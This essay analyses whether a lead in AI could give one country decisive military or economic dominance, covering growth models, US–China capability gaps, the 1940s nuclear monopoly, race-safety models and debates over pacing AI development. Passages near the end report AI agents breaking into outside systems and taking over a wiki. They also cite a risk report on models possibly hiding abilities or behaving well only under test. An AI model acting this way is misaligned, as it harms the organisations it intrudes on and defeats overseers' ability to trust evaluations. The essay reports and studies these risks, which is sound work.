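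Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that factories, robots and other physical capital would double about every year once AGI existed. At that rate, a country that started this growth two years before an equal rival would have four times as much capital, while a six-month lead would give it only about 1.4 times as much. Forethought later added that growth might be faster after an intelligence explosion in software.

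A lead of months could be decisive only if software alone were almost enough for dominance. Aschenbrenner thought it might be, because the leading country could hack its enemy's forces and threaten enemy leaders with small swarms of deadly drones. But an enemy with nuclear weapons might still be able to retaliate.

### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrents?

Aschenbrenner believed that a couple of years' lead would be enough to disarm a nuclear power "without taking significant casualties". He thought better sensors would find the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry missiles. Millions of mouse-sized drones would cross the border unnoticed and sabotage the weapons. Robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, and AI might find a way to disable warheads remotely.

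Many nuclear strategists doubt that any technology could reliably prevent nuclear retaliation, because even a small failure would be catastrophic. China has about 600 warheads. If a surprise attack destroyed 95% of them, 30 would be left, and if missile defences stopped 90% of those, three could still hit cities. Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists, argued in 1946 that a good chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack, even if retaliation is not certain. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani applied similar reasoning to AI in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and concluded that AI was unlikely to end nuclear deterrence.

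Each of Aschenbrenner's methods also has difficulties. Seawater blocks radio waves and most light, so finding submarines takes sensors spread across a vast area, however good the software. A cyberattack on nuclear forces would have to work the first time against isolated systems that the attacker had never been able to test, and a failed attempt would warn the victim. As evidence for missile defence, Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when the defenders intercepted 99% of about 300 missiles. Many of these were in fact slow drones, and none carried a nuclear warhead. Even a 99% chance of stopping each of 300 nuclear missiles would give defenders only about a 5% chance of stopping them all (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

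The strategists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press take the danger more seriously. They calculated in 2006 that an American surprise attack would have a good chance of destroying all of Russia's long-range nuclear forces. They have since argued that better sensors and more accurate weapons are making nuclear forces harder to protect. Their work makes Aschenbrenner's prediction more plausible over the long term. But no American president tried to use the advantage they described, perhaps because even a good chance of success did not justify the risk of losing American cities.

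The United States has about 3,700 warheads and 14 submarines that carry nuclear missiles, while China has about 600 warheads and six such submarines. China would therefore probably need a larger lead in AI to disarm the United States than the United States would need to disarm China. That is somewhat reassuring for Americans who fear a Chinese lead, but it doesn't help democracies that have no nuclear weapons and no firm promise of American protection.

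The weaker side would also have time to respond. It could build decoys, move more of its missiles around, or prepare to launch them at the first sign of an attack. It might also sabotage the leading side's data centres. The leading side might overcome all of these measures if it were several years ahead, but probably not if it were only a few months ahead.

### The arithmetic of a head start

Suppose that AI lets the leader's economy grow 30% a year while the rival's grows 3%. If they start out equal, the leader's will be about ten times as large after ten years:

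(1.30 ÷ 1.03)¹⁰ ≈ 10.

This assumes that the rival goes ten years without comparable AI. If the rival starts growing at 30% two years after the leader, the gap stops widening at

(1.30 ÷ 1.03)² ≈ 1.6.

That is about the present ratio between the American and Chinese economies at market exchange rates, and the United States cannot dominate China with it.

A two-year delay matters much more if growth keeps accelerating. Suppose the leader grows 30% in the first year, 60% in the second, 120% in the third and so on, and the rival goes through the same stages two years later. The table shows how many times larger the leader's economy would be in each case.

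| Year | Leader grows 30%, rival stays at 3% | Both grow 30%, rival starts two years later | Growth rate doubles every year, rival starts two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 18.6 |

In the last column, the rival is never more than two years behind. The gap widens because the leader grows more in each two-year period than in the one before. A short head start can therefore produce a large and growing advantage if growth accelerates or if the leader keeps the rival from starting.

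But acceleration cannot go on forever. When the leader reaches the limits of technology or runs short of materials, its growth will slow while the rival's is still speeding up, and the gap will start to close. To make its superiority last, the leader would have to use it before then.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought considered whether a country could gain a decisive advantage through this kind of growth without attacking anybody. The essay is explicitly speculative, and it acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much. Its argument is that AGI lets a country turn output into more labour, by building AI systems and robots, and that this labour then produces more output. In the equation Forethought uses,

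*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

*Y*₀ is the size of the economy at the start, *t* is time, and *k* determines how quickly growth accelerates. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times the size of the economy, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. If the larger economy starts out growing at 6% a year and the smaller one at 3%, the larger will be 3.5 times the size of the smaller after ten years and 11 times its size after fifteen. (The equation makes the larger economy infinite before the end of the seventeenth year, so it can describe only the early part of the process.)

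Trade complicates this result because if other countries trade freely with one another, they grow like one large economy. A country with 25% of world output, like the United States, would then fall behind the other 75%. It would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Forethought thinks AI could take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output grew about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise relative to other countries would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

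No country is self-sufficient. Without ASML, for example, the United States would have to reinvent the most advanced chip-making machines. Forethought supposes that ending trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. It argues that a country with more than half of world output could accept this, because the loss would be brief if output was soon doubling at least once a year. Just threatening to end trade might also win that country favourable terms of trade.

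The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that other countries can copy the leader. They can take machines apart, hire spies and distil the leader's models. Sometimes they can learn enough from an announcement. OpenAI made models like o1 much easier to build when it published a graph showing that o1 did better the longer it reasoned. The leader would also have strong reasons to share its technology. American AI is worth most when it can direct workers and machines, and most of the world's workers and machines are abroad. An American company might therefore sell its AI to a German manufacturer, which would use it to build advanced robots in Germany. Washington could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose a great deal of money and might lose their customers to Chinese competitors.

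One commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought copying would become much harder once AI systems did all the research, because no human employees would know secrets they could leak and human spies could not join a company staffed by AI. The commenter concluded that even a small country could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This is plausible for research methods, but foreign buyers could still take apart the robots it exported and learn how they were made. If progress in software slowed, other countries might also catch up before the leader's industry had outgrown theirs.

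Forethought concluded that one country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thought this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their controls on AI chips. This supports Amodei's idea of a coalition more than the idea of American dominance. The United States would struggle to outgrow the world alone, and Forethought notes that shutting out other democracies would conflict with American values. One country might also outgrow the rest after a coup, because a small group that controlled the country through obedient AI could forbid sales that would spread the technology.

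Even a very large economic lead would end once growth reached its limits, unless the leader claimed something that others could not later obtain. Forethought suggests this could be the resources of the solar system, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output might make its lead permanent by taking and keeping 90% of those resources. This is a concrete route from a temporary lead to a lasting one, but it requires the leader to dominate the world economy first.

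### What a RAND model adds

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, studied the same problem for RAND by running a model of two competing economies 4,000 times, with different assumptions each time. The leader starts with better AI, wider use of it and more hardware, and keeps this initial advantage for three months to two years. Sytsma tracked whether the gaps closed or reinforced one another over twenty years.

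The economies moved back towards equality in about 20% of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within twenty years. A longer head start made this somewhat more likely. In economies where investment adjusted quickly, extending the head start from three months to two years raised the share of runs with such a gap from 46% to 62%.

These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend heavily on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the assumptions. The most important assumption is whether a lead in AI quality helps the leader extend it, as it would in an intelligence explosion. Sytsma drew the value of this effect evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive by assumption in about five-eighths of the runs. Nearly four-fifths of those runs ended with a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the rest. The model mostly shows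 how much the outcome depends on this effect, and it cannot be used to predict whether the effect will be positive.

The top of that range also depends on assumptions. Sytsma started with an estimate that automated research would make software improve about four times as fast. Sytsma then assumed that half of this improvement affects the general quality of a country's technology, and that a quarter of the speedup remains an advantage after others have copied what they can. If others copied more, an intelligence explosion would give the leader a smaller advantage.

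Sytsma also used the model to test whether the follower can still respond once the leader is five times as rich. The response was a package of measures that slows the leader's research and hardware purchases. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of the cases with one. Waiting to see who wins is therefore much riskier if AI improves itself, whether the follower is China or a democracy.

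### How far behind China is in 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

In May 2026, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI uses a method from school examinations, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty δ, the chance of a correct answer is

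1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(δ − θ)).

CAISI then looked for the American models of about the same ability and checked when they came out.

How far Chinese models appear to trail American ones depends on the test. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as American models that were only two months old. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, it scored 90%, compared with 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, the scores were 44% and 78%. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, even unintentionally, so the private one is probably better evidence. According to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months.

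Other reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put it at 2.7% in April, and the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. These figures are consistent with estimates of a several-month gap. When the best models approach full marks, their scores have to be close, and a few points can hide a large difference. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, DeepSeek's model was six points behind but made two and a half times as many mistakes.

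American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that the US led China by six to twelve months, but in July Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared to close the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of designing web pages. A week later, British and American government testers published weaker results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, the American models gained full control of the target in about 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 never did.

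The second result is better evidence of strategic power, because hacking matters more than web design for military dominance. But Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the trend favoured China for a time. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported a British finding that the best open models, most of them Chinese, were four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. After Washington and the American companies tightened their restrictions in November, Parekh described the overall American lead, previously three to six months, as growing to nine.

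Several months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the current lead, but CAISI compared only publicly released models, and a company may have a better one that it has not released. The estimates also measure how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will take to match what the leader has now. The second gap is the one that matters for dominance, but it is harder to estimate because it depends on how fast each side will improve.

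In an intelligence explosion, a short lead in time could become a large lead in capability. If American research became ten times as fast, as Aschenbrenner expected, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at the old pace. CFR thought the gap might already be widening because American companies were using AI to develop their next models. Chinese companies can do the same, but with fewer chips.

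### Why China is years behind in chips but only months behind in models

Huawei produces about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, thought it unlikely to catch up by 2030. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the amount of AI computing power added worldwide each year was growing about 2.5-fold annually. If Huawei's output grew at that rate, it would reach Nvidia's present level in about three and a half years, but by then Nvidia would probably be far ahead again.

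China has also obtained foreign chips, so its total computing power is greater than its own chips provide. Bogaart and colleagues found that since 2022 about 10% of the world's AI computing power had ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The gap between individual data centres is even wider. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest data centres had about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expected the Chinese centre to stay far behind until at least 2028.

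Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these figures would suggest, partly because the leader has to try many ideas that fail, while a follower can often see which one worked. Distillation also helps followers, because a stronger model's answers are excellent training material. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 was good at web design and much worse at hacking. American companies don't limit help with web pages, but their safeguards block much of the help with cyberattacks, which leaves fewer answers to copy.

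Distillation depends on access to the leader's models. A follower that relied entirely on distillation would always be waiting for the next American release. This matters little while companies release their best models within months of training them, but a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might keep its best model for its own research. Its rivals could then learn much less from it. But companies are also under pressure to release, because they need revenue from customers to pay for chips and each fears that a competitor will release first.

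Open models spread progress more freely. In 2024, Chinese companies were learning from American open models, and Aschenbrenner noted that one Chinese model had almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2. Now Chinese companies publish most of the best open models and can learn from one another. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A rival that steals a model's weights can shorten the gap much more suddenly.

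Export controls work more slowly. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia alone. But chips remain valuable after a rival has copied the model that runs on them. If both countries had the same model and used all their computing power to run it, the United States could run about seven copies for every Chinese one. The lead in months therefore understates how much more work American AI could do. The extra copies would also speed up American research, though perhaps not sevenfold, since they may run out of useful experiments to try.

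### What the leader has to lead in

These measurements show a lead in models and chips, but to dominate militarily a country also needs factories, robots and electricity, and China is ahead in all three. According to The Next Web, China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, although private investors spend 23 times as much on AI in the United States as in China. *Situational Awareness* notes that in a decade China built about as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total. Chinese companies are still adding more. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes one such project off China's southern coast, a pair of floating wind turbines as tall as a 73-storey building.

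These strengths could offset an American lead in models. Suppose China started with twice as many robots and factories, and AI let each country double its stock every year. The United States would need a one-year head start to match China, and its present lead is shorter. Better American designs might make each factory more productive, but China would have comparable AI before American industry overtook Chinese industry.

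Bauschard suggests judging a capability gap by whether it lets one side do something the other cannot stop, whether the AI works reliably outside a test, and whether the advantage will last beyond the next release. By these standards, the American advantage in hacking matters more than the overall American lead, but it is also more fragile because open models have been catching up. Neither advantage is close to decisive in late 2026.

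### The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Americans disagreed widely about how long this would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the government's wartime science, said in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty. In September 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, although the Soviets had tested one three weeks earlier.

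Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, underestimated how much uranium the Soviet Union could find and did not know how much its spies had learned. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, had given the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb, and their first bomb was close to a copy. This history is a reason for some caution about forecasts that controls on materials will hold back a determined rival for ten or fifteen years, although advanced chips have so far been harder to copy than a bomb.

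The Americans were also slow to turn the atomic bomb into usable military power. They had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and a large crew needed about two days to assemble each one. In May 1949 an American military committee concluded that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, but would not make the country surrender or keep its army out of Western Europe. While only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

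Some prominent people wanted to threaten the Soviet Union or attack it before it had its own atomic bomb. President Truman refused, partly because Americans had just finished a world war and did not want another. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, with inspections and punishment for violators, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The American lead was not large enough to force the Soviet Union to agree without sacrifices Americans were unwilling to make.

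AI can help to build better AI, whereas atomic bombs did not help anyone to build more bombs. The leader in AI could therefore advance much faster than America did with atomic weapons in the 1940s, at least in software. It would still need factories to make drones, interceptors and sensors, as America did to make the bombs.

The American nuclear monopoly ended long before the Soviet Union caught up. In the summer of 1949, the United States had well over a hundred atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union tested its only one. The Soviet Union stayed far behind for more than a decade, but it built enough weapons to make an American attack too dangerous. A country that is behind in AI may not need to match the leader either, if its own AI can protect its missiles, computer networks and commanders.

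## Whether the winner would control its AI, and how much lead can be spent on safety

Max Tegmark expects companies to build AGI before anybody can control it, in which case no human would win the race. Supporters of the race usually reply that a lead gives a country time to make AI safe. The dispute is therefore partly about how long that takes, and how long a country can work on it with a rival close behind.

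### Tegmark's suicide race

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark thought companies were building thinking machines without understanding brains, just as engineers built aeroplanes without first working out how to build a mechanical bird. He complained that most work on *alignment*, the attempt to give AI the goals its makers intend, had only trained models not to say bad things. He compared this to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views.

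He also did not believe the companies were keeping a better plan secret. A company that lost the race would still want the winner's AI to be under control, so it would gain by sharing any method that worked. But a company might keep such a method secret, because it may also help competitors build a better model.

Tegmark distinguishes an arms race from a suicide race. The tables below show the difference with invented numbers, of which only the order matters. In each cell, the democracies' result comes first and China's second. In an arms race, the winner ends up better off than the loser:

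| Arms race | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies hold back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Democracies race | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a suicide race, both sides lose everything if either of them reaches AGI:

| Suicide race | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Democracies race | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The arms race model is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 2 instead of the 3 it would get if neither raced. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) attribute this model to supporters of racing, but they reject it themselves. They think the dangers of hurried development outweigh the benefits of winning, which may be smaller than they seem, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race too.

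In the suicide race, nobody gains by racing. But a side that is sure the other will race loses nothing by racing too, so under the payoffs in Tegmark's table, the two sides will hold back only if each trusts the other to do so.

Most people's views fall between the two tables. Suppose the winner has a probability *q* of controlling its AI, and everyone gets 0 if it fails. If China holds back, the democracies get an average of 4*q* from racing and 3 from holding back, so racing is better only if *q* is above 75%. If China races, they get an average of 2*q* from racing and *q* from holding back, so racing is better however small the chance of control. So below 75%, each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, and race if it didn't. Someone who puts the chance of control at 60% therefore has good reason to want an agreement, but may still favour racing without one.

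Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that earlier arms races carried the dangers of being overtaken and of war, but not the danger of losing control of an AI. A state with a decisive advantage might become the first ruler of the international order, but if its AI escaped control, they write, the AI might rule instead.

### Tool AI

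Tegmark wanted countries to go "full steam ahead" with *tool AI*, which he defined as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. It could design drugs, drive cars and teach children. He thought it could provide almost everything people were excited about, so they would lose little by waiting another couple of decades for AGI.

He wanted each country's safety standards for AI to resemble its rules for medicines and aircraft. Regulators expect a jet engine to have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing in any hour, and he thought the makers of AGI should have to show that it met a similar limit before anyone was allowed to use it. The standards would cover the development as well as the sale of systems that might be impossible to control. He expected the United States and China to adopt such rules out of self-interest, then harmonise them and press other countries to follow.

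Nobody knows how to calculate such a figure for AGI, so Tegmark's standard would in effect ban it for an unknown length of time. He could reply that this ignorance is a good reason not to build it. It is also hard to tell in advance whether a system is a tool or something more dangerous. OpenAI presumably regarded the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 as tools before the attack.

He thought it highly unlikely that anyone would solve the control problem in time if companies simply kept "scaling rapidly", but his forecast did not rule out a solution if they slowed down.

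### A model of rivalry and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

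A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his colleagues looked for the equilibrium, the level of precautions at which no team could do better by changing its own.

If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, each of *n* teams chooses

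*s* = *μ* ÷ (*en*),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. If every team knows every other team's skill, the leader chooses

*s* = Δ ÷ *e*,

again up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in skill over the second team. The leader can therefore convert its lead directly into safety. With *e* at 1, it can afford exactly as much safety as it has lead. With *e* at 0.5 it can afford twice as much, because the second team would rather lose to a careful rival than win recklessly.

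The table gives the chance of disaster for *μ* = 1, when dropping every precaution makes up for the largest possible gap in skill.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's skill known | Each team knows its own | All skills known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know their positions. A leader who can see that the second team is close behind drops most of its precautions, whereas a team that doesn't know its own position has less reason to. Publishing monthly estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models could therefore make the race less safe, though governments would no doubt make their own estimates anyway.

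The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows the real values of *μ* or *e*. The model also assumes that safety only slows a team down, that teams cannot make agreements, and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In reality, a company whose AI keeps misbehaving may lose time dealing with the damage, and a reckless developer in third place can let its AI escape.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and that those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Real developers have far more at stake and much longer to think. But if they behave similarly, an American lead might make American companies more careful and Chinese ones less so.

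### Cashing in a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner agreed in 2024 that nobody knew how to control superintelligence, but he thought the problem was solvable. In *Situational Awareness* he suggested that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it for safety, for instance by doing extra alignment work during an intelligence explosion. He thought whether this was possible could easily depend on whether the lead was two years or two months.

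This answers Tegmark only if alignment takes months. If it takes decades, even a two-year lead is too short. The plan also needs the lead for both safety and military superiority. A country that was two years ahead and spent 18 months on safety would have only six months left to turn its AI into weapons.

He may have been right that a country far in front would be safer than one in a close race. But this does not mean that countries should race, because they may reduce their precautions to gain the lead that would give them time for those precautions. A democracy can avoid this problem to the extent that its lead comes from denying China chips.

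### Amodei's two essays on pacing

By September 2026 Amodei wanted to use some of the lead for safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier* attributes the change to the sudden acceleration of AI research that summer and the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He wrote that less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

He had seen little sense in a pause when people proposed one in 2023, because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He said researchers could learn an almost endless amount from the models of 2026 about how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thought that if slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable,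 they could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments where competition law got in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did.

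Bauschard reports that Amodei also argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. This is close to the formula in *Racing to the Precipice* when enmity is at its maximum. Amodei wanted an extra year or two, but Parekh reports him as saying that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. That lead is too short to provide the extra time unless it grows or China slows down too, which explains why he combined pacing with export controls and international coordination.

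In Part 2, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a leading model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine such models, and the government could block their release or internal use. The law would also require embedded evaluators and stop companies from training or using models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match.

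The remaining principle would limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI. After building a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wanted to prevent what he called full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without any human involvement or understanding.

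Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment, during which it could still use the new model for safety and security work. According to Parekh, the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new leading models until it could better detect misuse. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than a hundred others were following.

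### Too little, or a gift to China

Not all the AI researchers and executives who responded were clearly for or against slowing down. Parekh writes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the September essay within hours, but that Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed with it and the US government called it a hoax.

Leavy (2026) argues for racing in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Leavy thinks that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open models that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. People downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open model, three billion times in six months. A developer cannot recall a model that anyone can download, so rules requiring someone to stay in charge of every model would be hard on American open models. This conflict is real,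 although the November rules apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Leavy's claim that a country can win by reaching superintelligence first assumes that the country would control it.

Other critics thought the delays were far too short. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he revised the 50 to 85. He calculated that if AI that nobody can stop is six model generations away, a 14-day wait after each generation would give humanity 84 extra days. He wants companies to stop unilaterally.

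The same calculation for the proposed law gives roughly 12 to 18 months. That would probably use up the entire American lead if China did not slow down as well. But waiting periods may delay progress by less than their full length, since researchers can keep working with older models.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate how much waiting periods would actually delay AI progress. If, from January 2027, every improvement to a model triggered a wait of 60 to 90 days, AI that could fully automate AI research would arrive about two months later. AI that could do nearly all white-collar work would arrive three and a half to five months later. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. Postponing one training run by six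 weeks would add only two or three days of delay, because other research continues. All these estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

On these estimates the United States could probably adopt the proposed law without falling behind. Lifland, who works on the AI Futures Project, objects that the law would not make AI nearly safe enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and will therefore require an agreement with China. Lifland wants the United States to pause first, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, so even this much more cautious plan would then be subject to Amodei's limit.

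In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) questions whether careful work by well-run companies could make the risk small. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will pull competitors towards better safety practices, but he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz considers even the best of those practices badly inadequate, so he thinks they don't justify the acceleration. He agrees with Amodei, however, that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.

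### Whether chips can rebuild a lead

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America can regain a lead of several months after using it for safety. Parrack puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one, and estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times as many chips as a Chinese competitor might do research 1.9 times as fast.

If that is right, an American company could use six months of its lead to work on safety, then regain those six months in about seven (6 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 6.7). America also wouldn't need all its chips to keep up in research. If China put half its computing power into research and America matched that amount, America would have 17 times as much computing power as China left for everything else (8.5 ÷ 0.5).

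Recent history is less encouraging, since Chinese companies have stayed within months of American ones despite having far fewer chips, partly by copying. Parrack accepts that theft or distillation could erase much of the American lead overnight. Chips may matter more now that AI does more of the research, but a company that wants to use its lead for safety still needs to protect its secrets first.

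Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow a company down. In 2026 OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Its agents broke into Hugging Face, took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. The company has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. If a steadier pace prevented such episodes, OpenAI might progress just as quickly. That is plausible for accidents that people notice, but a company saves no such time by preventing a failure that would have stayed hidden until much later.

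### What evaluators found in 2026

Nobody can yet test whether a superintelligence would obey its makers, so the evidence comes from weaker models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low".

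Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody had discovered. If they did, Anthropic considered its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. It also acknowledged that the models might be hiding abilities, might change suddenly as they grew, and might recognise tests more often than it believed, which could allow them to behave well only until a test was over.

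Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

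METR thought the models were safe mainly because their capabilities were limited. A race makes models more capable and so removes that reason, which makes it harder to race safely. METR had already begun to see this happening by November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research.

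Outsiders are also limited in what they can check. The October review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of its risk report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much wider access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other companies speed up.

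Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had predicted this kind of trouble. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replied that banks accept supervisors because the government makes them. He thought evaluators who depended on a company's goodwill would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at Enron, and that many would apply for much better-paid jobs at the company they were checking. Amodei's November proposal to make evaluators compulsory answers part of this objection, but it would not settle who decides what the evaluators may publish. China's government would have little reason to trust a report that left out the best evidence.

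### The trade-off in numbers

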